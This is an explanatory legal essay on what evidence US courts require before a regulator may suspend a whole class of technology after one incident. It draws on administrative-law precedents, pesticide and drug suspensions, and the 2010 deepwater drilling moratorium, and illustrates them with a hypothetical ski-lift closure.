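# Suspending a Whole Technology After One Incident: What Evidence Courts Require

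## Emergency suspensions and how courts review them

A class-wide suspension halts every product, site or operator of one kind, including those that have had no incident. Regulators use it after a serious accident, when they know that one unit has failed but don't yet know whether the rest will. In 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico after one well blew out, and companies that had no part in the accident sued.

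Suppose a federal agency licenses ski lifts. A grip on one lift lets go of the cable, a chair falls, and people die. The next day the agency closes all sixty lifts of the same type. One owner's lift has run for eleven winters without a fault. The closure means she will lose the season, so she sues. She accepts that the failed lift was dangerous but argues that nobody has shown that hers is.

Besides class-wide suspension, regulators have other ways to take a dangerous technology out of use, and each raises a different legal question. In a recall, a manufacturer takes back or repairs one product because of a defect. The recall may include units that have never failed, but they share a maker and a design. When an agency suspends a single licence, the evidence concerns the holder, such as her maintenance and inspections. A permanent ban removes the whole class, and an agency normally adopts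 one slowly, after studies and public comment. A class-wide suspension is legally awkward because it is as broad as a ban and about as fast as suspending a single licence. The agency acts against people because of something that happened to someone else, usually before investigators have finished. If the suspension runs for a set period, lawyers call it a moratorium.

### What the court asks

In the United States the ski-lift owner would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act and how courts review their actions. Its review provision, section 706 of the U.S. Code's *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* (2014), requires courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion, or otherwise not in accordance with law". A separate clause covers action that exceeds the agency's statutory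 authority. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first determine what power the statute grants and where its limits are, without deferring to the agency, and then ask whether the agency used that power sensibly. The owner would therefore first argue that Congress authorized the agency to close an individual lift but not a whole type of lift. The court would consider the agency's reasons only if she lost that argument.

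The leading case on the reasons an agency must give is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), known as *State Farm*. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, traces the duty to give reasons back more than a century and calls the 1983 version demanding. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had ordered manufacturers to fit new cars with "passive restraints", meaning airbags or seatbelts that close by themselves. It expected airbags in 60% of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40%. By 1981 manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and drivers would be able to detach most of those belts and leave them detached. The agency decided that it could no longer count on much benefit for a cost of around $1 billion, so it withdrew the whole requirement, and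 insurers sued.

The Supreme Court said that review under this test is narrow, and that a judge may not substitute her own policy for the agency's. But the agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". An agency normally fails if it relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider, or ignored an important aspect of the problem. It also fails if its explanation contradicts its own evidence, or is too implausible to be explained by expertise or an honest difference of view.

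These tests apply fairly easily to the lift case. The "relevant factors" are the ones in the statute. If Congress told the agency to consider passenger safety, the agency cannot close sixty lifts to avoid bad press. An "important aspect of the problem" might be that twenty of the sixty lifts have a second, independent grip. The agency could still close those twenty, but it would have to explain why the second grip doesn't justify keeping them open.

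NHTSA lost most plainly on its failure to consider alternatives. If detachable belts were the problem, the obvious answer was to require airbags, which the agency still thought effective, but its statement did not discuss that option. All nine justices agreed that this omission was fatal. The Supreme Court added that an agency need not consider every imaginable alternative, but airbags counted because they were already in the standard that the agency was withdrawing. For a suspension, the comparable option would be a measure already available to the regulator, such as an inspection followed by reopening. If the agency has ordered inspections after earlier lift failures and this time goes straight to closure, it should explain why.

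The justices split five to four on the detachable belts, the part of the case that bears most directly on class-wide orders. Surveys showed that belt use more than doubled among drivers whose cars had automatic belts. NHTSA refused to extend that result to all cars because the surveyed cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were unusual. The Supreme Court left that decision to the agency, holding that judges should be most hesitant to intrude on questions of whether a finding about some units applies to the rest.

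A regulator who reasons from one broken lift to fifty-nine others would quote that passage first, but NHTSA lost despite it. The majority accepted the agency's reading of the surveys but found that it had not addressed inertia, which favours the use of automatic belts because a belt keeps working by itself once a driver reattaches it. Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought the agency's explanation was not a model but was adequate. Reasonable judges can disagree about how much an agency must explain when it makes a prediction from little data, as a regulator who suspends a class the day after an accident necessarily does.

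Both sides in a suspension case could also use what *State Farm* says about changes of policy. An agency that changes course must give a reasoned analysis for the change. The lift agency licensed all sixty lifts as safe and now treats them as unsafe, so the owner can argue that it must explain to her what it learned. The agency can answer that one of the lifts killed people. It can also point out that the Supreme Court, in the same opinion, denied any presumption against safety regulation as such. The Court described the presumption as one against changes that the record does not support.

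### The agency's own reasons, and the record

Suppose the lift agency's order says only that "an accident has occurred", and its lawyers later tell the judge about a metallurgy report, a bad batch of steel and a similar failure in Austria. The judge must ignore this evidence if the agency did not rely on it when it issued the order. The rule comes from the Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had stopped the managers of a utility holding company from profiting on preferred stock that they bought while the SEC was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The SEC based its order on fairness rules that it attributed to earlier court decisions, but the courts had made no such rules. The Supreme Court would not uphold the order on the basis of findings that the SEC might have made but had not.

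The case then went back to the SEC, which reached the same result but this time based it on the holding-company statute and its own experience with reorganisations. In 1947 the Supreme Court upheld the second order. It also restated the rule that a court judges an agency solely on the grounds the agency invoked, and that the agency must state them clearly enough that nobody has to guess. A regulator that loses a suspension case because of its stated reasons may therefore write a better order and close the lifts again. The first ruling may still matter a great deal to an owner with one winter at stake.

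In the 1947 case, the SEC had no proof that the managers had done anything wrong. It reasoned that managers in their position had the means and the temptation to manipulate a reorganisation, and that harm could follow even without bad intent. The Supreme Court accepted that some abuses may be preventable only by prohibitions that apply whether or not a particular transaction was fair. American law has therefore long allowed an agency to act on the features of a situation without proof of individual fault. It is unclear how far this extends from share dealing to machinery, because the SEC was applying a broad phrase, "detrimental to the public interest", and a statute about imminent danger gives an agency less discretion.

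The court tests those reasons against the administrative record, meaning what the agency had before it when it decided. Section 706 of Title 5 of the U.S. Code directs the court to review the whole record, or the parts that the parties cite, so an agency cannot rely on a helpful page and withhold the rest. The record of an ordinary rulemaking can run to thousands of pages, including comments from people affected, while the record after an accident may hold only an incident report, some photographs and a few emails between engineers. An accident inquiry that reports six months later normally comes too late to help either side in a case about the original order, though it would matter to a decision to extend the suspension.

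Section 706 also contains a test for agency decisions made after a formal hearing. The court asks whether "substantial evidence" supports the agency's findings, which means evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. The evidence need not persuade the judge or outweigh the evidence on the other side. Emergency orders rarely follow a hearing, so this test mostly applies to them when the particular safety statute calls for it. Both tests can apply to the same rule. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court noted that Congress wanted substantial evidence behind findings under the car-safety statute, even though the test for the rule as a whole was arbitrariness.

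### Proof needed to act, and closeness of review

People often confuse how much proof the regulator needs before it may act with how closely a court checks the regulator's view that it has that proof. The lift statute sets the proof required, for example by allowing a suspension if a lift "may endanger" passengers or if it "is likely to" injure them. Section 706, or a review clause in the lift statute, sets how closely the court checks.

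Courts defer to an agency's judgment that the evidence meets the statutory threshold, but this deference does not lower the threshold. Suppose the agency's engineers estimate a one in ten chance that any other lift has the same weak grip. That is probably enough under a "may endanger" statute. Under a "likely" statute the agency loses, however deferential the judge, because its own finding falls short of what Congress required. Now suppose the statute requires "likely", the agency's engineers estimate 60%, and the owner's expert estimates 30%. The judge does not hold a trial to decide who is right, but asks whether 60% is a reasonable reading of the record. The owner can therefore lose even if the judge finds the owner's expert more convincing.

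The same split explains how an agency can act lawfully without direct evidence. In *State Farm* the Supreme Court said that withdrawing the rule would not be arbitrary merely because no evidence directly supported the agency's conclusion. Data often fail to settle a question, and the agency must then decide based on facts and probabilities. But it may not merely recite the words "substantial uncertainty". It has to explain the evidence that exists, and it generally has to justify acting before it looks for more. A regulator responding to a recent accident has a stronger reason not to wait than NHTSA did, because people will be riding the other lifts while it looks.

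The fullest recent treatment of poor data is the Supreme Court's decision in *Federal Communications Commission v. Prometheus Radio Project* (2021). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting, had loosened its limits on how many newspapers and stations one owner could hold in a market, predicting that this was unlikely to harm ownership by women and minorities. Its evidence was weak. Two data sets showed that the number of minority-owned outlets fell slightly after an earlier loosening in the 1990s and later rose, and the FCC had no data on ownership by women. A federal appeals court threw the decision out and told the FCC to find better support, through new research or deeper theoretical analysis.

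The Supreme Court reversed unanimously. An agency's action must fall within a "zone of reasonableness", but the Administrative Procedure Act imposes no general duty on agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. The FCC had acknowledged the gaps in its data and repeatedly asked the public for better evidence. Opponents cited two studies that seemed to show harm, but the Court found it sufficient that the FCC had considered both and interpreted them differently.

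This should reassure regulators, though it offers less support for emergency orders than it appears to. The FCC's prediction survived partly because the agency had spent years asking for contrary evidence and had received none that settled the matter. An agency that closes sixty lifts overnight has not asked anyone for evidence. It can admit what it doesn't know, as the FCC did, and immediately invite the owners to send in their inspection records, but it cannot treat their silence as evidence on the first day.

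### What changed in 2024

American courts no longer defer to agencies on what statutes mean, though they still defer on some other questions. From 1984, the *Chevron* doctrine required courts to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still learn from the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it early and has kept to it. An agency has no such history if it first claims, in the week after an accident, that it can suspend a whole class of technology.

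The same opinion did not change how courts review an agency's factual findings. The Supreme Court reasoned that Section 706 requires courts to decide questions of law and sets a deferential standard only for factfinding and policy. Congress can also give an agency discretion, for instance by using a word such as "appropriate". The court then determines the limits of that discretion and checks that the agency engaged in reasoned decision-making within them. In *After Chevron*, Bamberger, Boccuzzi and colleagues (2024) warn against overstating the change, since the old doctrine applied only to ambiguous statutes.

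In the lift case, a judge would now decide independently what "imminent danger" means, but would still be reluctant to overrule the engineers on how often the grips crack. Whether a one-in-ten chance of a cracked grip is an imminent danger seems to be partly a question of law and partly one of fact, and the Supreme Court conceded that its older cases on such mixed questions were far from consistent.

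A year later, in *Seven County* (May 2025), a case about environmental impact statements, the justices stressed that courts should give agencies "substantial deference" on choices that depend on facts and context. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *Reason Rules in Seven County SCOTUS Decision*, the Court warned judges against micromanaging such choices within a broad zone of reasonableness. Fredrikson, another law firm, takes this as a sign that the Court does not mean to extend *Loper Bright* to factual issues. That seems a fair reading, but the decision may not apply as fully to emergency suspensions. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the justices clarified the old standard, modified it or announced a new one. The statute in that case also only requires agencies to study a project's effects and doesn't empower them to shut anything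 down. A judge might want more from the agency when an owner has lost her season than when the dispute is about the length of a report.

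## How much danger a statute requires before a regulator may suspend

Congress sets a separate danger threshold for each industry, so evidence that supports a suspension under one statute can be insufficient under another. The table compares five federal powers. The U.S. Code's *Administrative review; suspension* gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) two ways to suspend a pesticide. *P.L. 75–717* (1938), the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covers new drugs. The U.S. Code's *Regulations and orders* contains the emergency power over aviation, and its *Emergency authority* contains the one over railways.

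| Power | Words that set the threshold | Who decides | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticides, ordinary suspension: 7 U.S.C. 136d(c)(1) | "action is necessary to prevent an imminent hazard" | EPA Administrator, after offering a hearing | Court of appeals, for substantial evidence; none if the company never asks for a hearing |
| Pesticides, emergency suspension: 7 U.S.C. 136d(c)(3) | "an emergency exists that does not permit" a hearing first | EPA Administrator | District court, only for arbitrariness or a procedural fault |
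| Drugs: 21 U.S.C. 355(e) | "an imminent hazard to the public health" | Secretary of Health and Human Services, or the acting Secretary | Section 355(h) covers refusals and withdrawals of approval and does not mention suspensions |
| Aviation: 49 U.S.C. 46105(c) | "of the opinion that an emergency exists related to safety in air commerce" | Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Court of appeals, under section 46110 |
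| Railways: 49 U.S.C. 20104 | "an emergency situation involving a hazard of death, personal injury", or significant environmental harm | Secretary of Transportation | Agency hearing, then court of appeals, under section 20114 |

The aviation statute requires the least of the regulator. The FAA Administrator may issue orders without notice and without following the usual hearing rules if, in her opinion, a safety emergency exists and requires immediate action. She must then begin a proceeding about the emergency at once. The statute sets no minimum probability of harm and does not require her to weigh costs. Section 706 still applies, so a court can review whether she had a rational basis for her opinion.

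A railway order needs more, because the Secretary must reach the decision through testing, inspection, investigation or research, and the order must describe the unsafe condition or practice that causes the emergency. Meeting these requirements could be difficult in the first days after a derailment, before anyone knows why the train left the track. The railway statute also lets an employee sue to compel an order if the Secretary's unreasonable failure to act may expose the employee to imminent physical injury.

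The drug statute uses the same phrase as the pesticide statute, "imminent hazard", but leaves the decision to the head of the department. Under federal regulations (eCFR), suspending a brand-name drug for imminent hazard automatically suspends the generic copies approved by reference to it, so a generic manufacturer can lose its market without any finding about its own product.

### The two pesticide suspensions

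Nobody may sell a pesticide in the United States without an EPA registration. EPA removes a pesticide permanently by cancelling its registration, which can take years. In March 1971, it gave notice that it meant to cancel the registrations of the insecticides aldrin and dieldrin, and hearings were still going on in August 1974. Suspension lets EPA stop sales while that process continues.

The U.S. Code (2008) defines an imminent hazard as a situation in which continued use of a pesticide during the cancellation proceeding "would be likely to result in unreasonable adverse effects". Another definition requires EPA to take into account the economic, social and environmental costs and benefits of using the pesticide before treating a risk as unreasonable. EPA therefore has to assess how likely the harm is during the proceeding, and whether it outweighs what farmers and others would gain from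 using the pesticide in that time.

In an ordinary suspension, EPA first notifies the registrant of its findings on imminent hazard. The registrant has five days to ask for a hearing, which normally must begin within another five. After all the evidence is presented, the presiding officer has ten days to make a recommendation, and the Administrator has seven more to decide. Sales continue during this process. If the registrant doesn't ask for a hearing, the suspension takes effect and no court may review it.

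In an emergency suspension, EPA stops sales before offering a hearing. The registrant can challenge the order in federal district court without waiting for that hearing, and so can another affected person if the registrant agrees. The court may consider only whether the order was arbitrary, capricious or an abuse of discretion, or whether EPA broke the required procedure. A plaintiff who wins gets only a stay of the order.

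### What courts accepted as an imminent hazard

The usual reading of "imminent hazard" comes from *Environmental Defense Fund Inc v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1972), in which an environmental group sued because EPA would not suspend aldrin and dieldrin. Judge Leventhal of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, wrote that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis. It required only a "substantial likelihood" of serious harm during the year or two that the administrative process would realistically take.

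EPA still declined to suspend in December 1972 but changed its mind in 1974, and Shell, the only American manufacturer, sued. In the D.C. Circuit's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the evidence of danger came mainly from animals. EPA had data indicating that the chemicals caused cancer in five strains of mice and thought there was a strong probability that they did so in rats. It had no human study. Government surveys had found dieldrin in more than 96% of human fat samples in each year from 1970 to 1972, so researchers could not assemble an unexposed group for comparison. EPA had not identified a safe dose either, because it believed the idea had no practical meaning for carcinogens.

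Shell argued that extrapolating from mice to people was speculation. The court answered that it would not demand "impossible proofs" from an agency that had made a substantial showing of danger. It also accepted EPA's explanation that the agency had changed its position because the evidence had changed. Pathologists had re-examined old slides, and better techniques had revealed more contamination in food than EPA expected.

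The ruling matters most for class-wide suspension because the court held that EPA could infer danger from general data about the pesticide. Shell, the citrus growers and the Agriculture Department had wanted evidence for every crop and region the order covered. The court did look at whether the uses exposed people in the same way, and found that most of the minor uses did, because growers sprayed the chemical or put it in the soil near the surface. EPA had left termite treatment out of the suspension because that use buries the chemical deep underground, where nobody disturbs it.

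The next dispute concerned two more insecticides, heptachlor and chlordane. The hearing judge recommended against suspension in December 1975 because he was hesitantly unwilling to find that they were "conclusively" carcinogens in laboratory animals. Twelve days later, the Administrator suspended most uses anyway. The D.C. Circuit upheld him in November 1976, in a decision reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1977). The court agreed that the hearing judge had asked for too much certainty, since a suspension needs substantial evidence, which does not have to be conclusive.

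The court also held that the registrant loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. EPA had to present enough evidence to make a case for suspension, and then the registrant had to persuade the agency that the pesticide was safe. Velsicol, the manufacturer, objected that the Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an order. The court replied that the clause assigns only the duty to produce evidence. In 1994, however, the Supreme Court adopted Velsicol's reading of the clause in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries*, a dispute about benefits for injured workers. A registrant could raise the objection again, and EPA would answer that the pesticide statute itself puts the burden on the registrant.

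### When EPA skipped the hearing

EPA first used its emergency power on February 28, 1979, against 2,4,5-T and Silvex, two weedkillers made mainly by Dow Chemical. The resulting case, *Dow Chemical Co. v. Blum*, decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in 1979, is a good test of how little evidence can be enough for a suspension.

EPA feared that the spraying caused miscarriages. Nine women near Alsea, Oregon, had complained in 1978, and EPA sent their questionnaire answers and other information to ten reviewers, mostly obstetricians and gynaecologists. All ten concluded that the data did not show a causal link. EPA then commissioned a larger study, which used hospital records from 1972 to 1977 to compare miscarriages in the sprayed region and a control region. The rate was significantly higher in the sprayed region, with a marked peak in June. Miscarriages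 also followed the pattern of spraying, with a lag of two or three months. The researchers warned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation.

The agency also had animal tests of TCDD, a toxic contaminant that manufacturers could not then avoid producing when they made either weedkiller. TCDD harmed the offspring of monkeys and rats at extremely low doses, and nobody had found a safe dose. The spring spraying season was about to begin.

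Dow found many weaknesses in the hospital study. It counted only miscarriages that led to a hospital stay, and doctors in the two regions might differ in whom they sent to hospital. The researchers left out hospitals in Idaho, where some women in the control region had gone. The whole result might depend on one unusual month, June 1976. After a 1976 factory accident exposed the Italian town of Seveso to large amounts of TCDD, early data had not shown a large rise in miscarriages. An EPA expert conceded that a rise should have appeared there if the Oregon findings were right.

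Congress had not defined "emergency", so Judge James Harvey had to. He compared the order to a temporary restraining order, which prevents immediate harm until a court can hold a hearing. He therefore applied the D.C. Circuit's test to a shorter period, finding that an emergency existed if serious harm was substantially likely during the three or four months that a suspension hearing would take. He named five factors to consider: how serious the harm was, how soon it would come, how probable it was, how the public would benefit from continued use in the meantime, and what information the Administrator had.

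Harvey refused to block either order. He thought some of Dow's criticisms cast serious doubt on the study, but Dow had offered little hard data to support them, and challengers had to show "a complete lack of foundation" for EPA's conclusions. He said he ruled with great reluctance and would not have ordered the suspensions himself on that information.

The evidence on Silvex was weaker still, since nobody had studied miscarriages among women exposed to it. EPA reasoned that Silvex was chemically similar to 2,4,5-T, contained the same contaminant, and would probably replace 2,4,5-T if it stayed on sale. Harvey found "minimal evidence" for the order but let it stand, partly because the four days of testimony had dealt almost entirely with 2,4,5-T. A company whose product is suspended because it resembles another should contest the resemblance directly.

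Parts of the ruling may be weaker precedent today. Harvey gave substantial deference to EPA's reading of "emergency". After *Loper Bright*, a judge would have to interpret the word independently, though he might well reach the same definition. Harvey also dismissed, in a footnote, Dow's complaint that EPA had not responded to its own employees' and contractors' criticism of the study. A judge might consider that argument more closely after *State Farm*, which was decided four years later.

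EPA lost its next major case, which concerned another weedkiller, dinoseb. In October 1986 it issued an emergency suspension of dinoseb, affecting about 300 products, after new information indicated that the chemical could cause birth defects, reduce men's fertility and poison the people who applied it. Four registrants asked for a hearing but withdrew within two weeks. The following April, vegetable and fruit growers in the Pacific Northwest sued, claiming that they had no practical alternative. A district court found the order arbitrary because EPA had known very little about dinoseb's value in that region.

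In January 1988 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on EPA's suspension of the pesticide dinoseb in *Love v. Thomas*. It found that EPA had done too little work for "even a rough and ready balancing" of risks and benefits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA*. But the court threw out the district court's injunction letting growers use dinoseb under special conditions, because Congress had allowed the courts only to stay a suspension.

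In its *Brief for the Federal Respondent in Opposition*, filed in the Supreme Court in 1989, the Justice Department objected mainly that the growers should never have got into court, because the registrants had given up their hearing, which under the statute bars review. Judge Norris had made the same point in dissent. The Justice Department also thought the Ninth Circuit was wrong about the evidence, but nobody asked the Supreme Court to consider that question.

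*Love* is hard to reconcile with the earlier cases, in which the D.C. Circuit and Judge Harvey had expected the pesticide's defenders to prove its benefits. Shell, however, had a full hearing in which to do so. Dow never conclusively showed that alternative weedkillers were inadequate, whereas the Northwest growers persuaded two courts that EPA had overlooked a serious regional problem. The safest reading is that a regulator can infer danger across a whole class from general data but should ask, before issuing the order, who depends on the product and has no substitute.

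Farmworkers and unions told the Supreme Court that the ruling would deter EPA from using its emergency powers at all. The Justice Department called this speculative. EPA did not issue another emergency suspension until August 2024, when it suspended every registration for products containing the weedkiller DCPA (EPA, 2024). The long gap is consistent with the farmworkers' prediction but doesn't prove it, because EPA could still use ordinary suspension or negotiate with manufacturers.

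### Phenformin and the drug standard

The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare, Joseph Califano, used the power to suspend drugs in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes pill. Phenformin could cause lactic acidosis, an often fatal build-up of acid in the blood. Doctors had seen many cases, but estimates of how often it happened varied widely. Califano gave doctors about three months to move patients to other treatments, which shows that "imminent" did not mean the drug had to be withdrawn immediately.

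Califano's criteria resemble the five that Judge Harvey later used for pesticides. He considered how severe the harm could be, how likely it was to occur before ordinary withdrawal proceedings finished, whether those proceedings would probably end in withdrawal, how losing the drug would affect current patients, and whether some other measure would protect the public. The phrase "imminent hazard to the public health" does not mention benefits, but Califano accounted for them through the fourth criterion, because diabetics who lose a treatment can also be harmed.

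Doctors who prescribed phenformin challenged its suspension in *Forsham v. Califano*, but a federal district court in Washington left the suspension in force. The "complete lack of foundation" test that Dow found so hard to meet came from a footnote in that decision. Under this test, an emergency order can stand even if the judge finds the evidence unconvincing, so critics can fairly say that the danger threshold is nearly impossible to enforce before a hearing.

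### Danger when the science is uncertain

Judge Harvey also relied heavily on *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, a 1976 decision of the full D.C. Circuit about lead in petrol. The Clean Air Act then let EPA regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". People took in lead from paint, food, water and exhaust, and EPA could not prove that exhaust alone had made anyone ill. The court held, by five votes to four, that a significant risk of harm was enough, rejecting the manufacturers' argument that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm. Harvey quoted the court's reasoning that the law and common sense demand preventive action "even if the regulator is less than certain" that harm would otherwise follow.

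*Ethyl* treats danger as a combination of probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse harm can meet the same statutory standard as a larger chance of a lesser one. A regulator who suspends a class of technology after one disaster will want a court to read the statute this way.

The Supreme Court went further in deferring to agencies on uncertain science in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, decided in June 1983, less than three weeks before *State Farm*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that certain wastes would release no radiation to the environment once permanently buried, though it acknowledged that this was uncertain. The justices unanimously upheld the assumption and said that courts should generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

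In that case, the court deferred to an agency that was discounting a danger to license plants. The decision therefore equally supports a regulator who suspends a technology on uncertain evidence and one who leaves it in use on the same evidence.

The main authority on the other side is the Benzene case of 1980, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had little evidence of harm near 10 parts per million. It assumed, as a matter of policy, that no level of a carcinogen is safe. Four justices held that OSHA first had to show that workers more likely than not faced a *significant* risk at the existing limit. A fifth justice voted against the rule for a different reason, but later courts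 have followed the four.

OSHA's assumption was close to the one the D.C. Circuit had accepted from EPA in the aldrin case. The outcomes differed partly because EPA had measured residues in people and food, while OSHA had not tied its assumption to a risk at the exposures it was regulating. The statutes also assign the burden of proof differently. Pesticide law requires the registrant to show safety, at least on the D.C. Circuit's reading, while the four justices required OSHA to show danger. They did not require scientific certainty, and they allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions when interpreting respectable evidence. The case concerned a permanent limit, not an emergency.

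In the ski lift example, the outcome depends on which of these tests applies. Suppose the agency estimates a 1 in 500 chance that another lift of the same type will collapse before its inquiry ends, and that a collapse would kill 100 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.2. Under a statute that requires harm to be "likely", the agency fails, because a 1 in 500 chance is far too low. It would probably fail the "substantial likelihood" test too. But if a court reads the statute as the judges read the law in *Ethyl*, the agency has a good argument, because the harm would be so large.

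The answer is different if the agency weighs costs. Closing the lifts avoids an expected loss of $2 million if the agency values each life at $10 million. If the closure would cost skiers and owners $30 million, the risk looks reasonable and the lifts stay open. If skiers can use other lifts nearby and the closure would cost only $1 million, the same risk is unreasonable. This is why EPA's finding that farmers had substitutes mattered so much in the Dow case.

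A court that asks about significant risk would also have to choose whose risk to measure. If 200,000 people ride these lifts during the inquiry, each faces roughly a one in a million chance of dying. The four justices in the Benzene case called a one in a billion chance of death from a drink of chlorinated water clearly insignificant, and said a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance from regularly breathing petrol vapour significant. One in a million is halfway between those two risks on a logarithmic scale. Under wording like the aviation clause, the agency head could probably close the lifts on that estimate if she believed there was an emergency and could explain why.

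## The 2010 deepwater drilling moratorium and the step from one rig to all

The leading American ruling against a class-wide suspension came out of the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On April 20, 2010, the rig exploded as its crew prepared to leave a BP exploratory well in the Gulf of Mexico, 52 miles from shore in almost 5,000 feet of water. Eleven workers died, and oil poured from the sea floor for almost three months. The fullest account of what the government did next is in *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar*, the final ruling in the litigation, written by appeals judge Southwick (2013).

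President Obama gave Ken Salazar, the Secretary of the Interior, thirty days to report on what extra precautions offshore drilling needed. Salazar released his Safety Report on May 27. Most of it dealt with better equipment, procedures and inspections. In the executive summary, he also recommended a six-month moratorium on permits for new wells that used floating rigs, and an immediate halt to work on 33 wells that companies were already drilling with them. The moratorium did not appear in the body of the report.

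On May 28, 2010, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar issued a one-page order suspending the drilling of new deepwater wells in the Gulf and the Pacific for six months. He found that such drilling posed "an unacceptable threat of serious and irreparable harm" to wildlife and the environment, and that operators needed to install more safety equipment. On May 30 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), then Interior's offshore drilling regulator, told leaseholders that "deepwater" meant more than 500 feet of water. It also wrote to the operators of the 33 affected wells. Existing wells kept producing, and BP could continue drilling the relief wells meant to stop the leak.

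Interior relied on two paragraphs of a regulation, 30 CFR 250.172. Paragraph (b) lets officials suspend activities that "pose a threat of serious, irreparable, or immediate harm or damage" to life, property or the environment. The wording comes from the Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act, the offshore leasing statute. Because "or" joins the three adjectives, a threat of serious harm seems to be enough even if the harm isn't immediate, so this threshold is easier to meet than the "imminent hazard" in pesticide law. Paragraph (c) allows a suspension when necessary to install safety equipment and does not mention a threat.

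Hornbeck Offshore Services, which ran supply vessels for deepwater drillers, sued on June 7, and about forty other companies joined the suit. Judge Martin Feldman in New Orleans heard the case on June 21 and ruled for the companies the next day.

### Feldman's reasons

In *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), Judge Feldman of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana blocked the moratorium with a preliminary injunction, a court order that controls what happens until the case ends. The companies had to show a substantial likelihood of winning, a substantial threat of irreparable injury, that this injury outweighed any harm to the government, and that an injunction would not damage the public interest. Feldman therefore decided only that the moratorium was probably arbitrary and capricious.

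Judge Feldman's main objection was that Salazar had studied one accident and then suspended drilling for everyone. He found that the Safety Report, which he called "incident-specific", did not analyze any hazard at the 33 permitted rigs. He wrote that the moratorium seemed to treat every company drilling new wells in more than 500 feet of water as an imminent danger "because one rig failed and although no one yet fully knows why". He asked whether all airplanes were dangerous because one was, and whether all oil tankers were like the Exxon Valdez.

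"Imminent danger" is a stricter standard than the one in the regulation. Feldman quoted the regulation correctly earlier in the opinion, and he would probably have reached the same result by applying its wording, since he found no analysis of any danger at the other rigs. But a regulator held to a judge's paraphrase may have to prove more than Congress required.

Interior did have some evidence about blowout preventers on other rigs. These are stacks of valves that seal a well when drillers lose control of it. Many contain shear rams, blades that cut through the drill pipe and close the well. In one study that Interior had consulted, the rams on three of six tested rigs failed to cut their pipe samples at 3,000 pounds per square inch. In a follow-up using 214 pipe samples, 7.5%, or about 16, did not shear below that pressure. Feldman called it "incomprehensible" that these studies could show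 that shear equipment fails at 500 feet.

The judge seems to have dismissed the studies too quickly. They don't explain the choice of 500 feet, but they suggest that a last line of defence might be unreliable on rigs that had nothing to do with BP. He made a better objection when he asked whether it is rational to say that all parts are flawed because some are. Half of the rigs in the first study had passed, and Salazar had not examined what equipment the 33 suspended rigs carried.

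The depth threshold was easier for Feldman to criticize. In the report, Salazar described the special risks of drilling beyond 1,000 feet but never mentioned 500 feet, a figure that first appeared in the notice to leaseholders. The government explained that jack-up rigs, which stand on the sea floor and are safer, can work only in depths up to 500 feet, so any deeper well needs a floating rig. Feldman accepted that nobody disputed this, and the report's executive summary recommended a halt on floating rigs. Interior could have avoided the problem by adding a sentence to the order explaining the 500-foot threshold.

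The companies also relied on the inspections MMS carried out after the explosion, which 27 of 29 rigs had passed. Feldman faulted Salazar for ignoring the other operators' safety records, but conceded that passing an inspection might mean little if the rules were inadequate or the inspectors were corrupt or incompetent. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that supported the moratorium, argued in *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* that this was the case. It cited reports by Interior's Inspector General of conflicts of interest at MMS, and the agency's habit of exempting deepwater wells from close study of spill risks. Interior's lawyers argued less bluntly that the inspectors had applied the old standards, and that the question was whether the rigs would meet the new ones.

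The government's weakest point was its treatment of its experts. Salazar stated in the report's executive summary that seven experts identified by the National Academy of Engineering had peer-reviewed the recommendations. Five of them and three other experts publicly disagreed with a blanket moratorium. Their draft had recommended a six-month halt only on exploratory wells deeper than 1,000 feet. According to Southwick, the Inspector General found that White House officials had inappropriately modified the report after the review, although nobody attributed wrongdoing to Interior.

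Interior's lawyers were right that the decision belonged to the Secretary, who could overrule his advisers. But Feldman was deciding how far to trust a short explanation, and he now had reason to doubt how Interior had produced it. The experts' position also helped the government, because they had accepted a halt on a whole class of wells, including wells with no history of trouble. They disagreed with Interior about how large that class should be.

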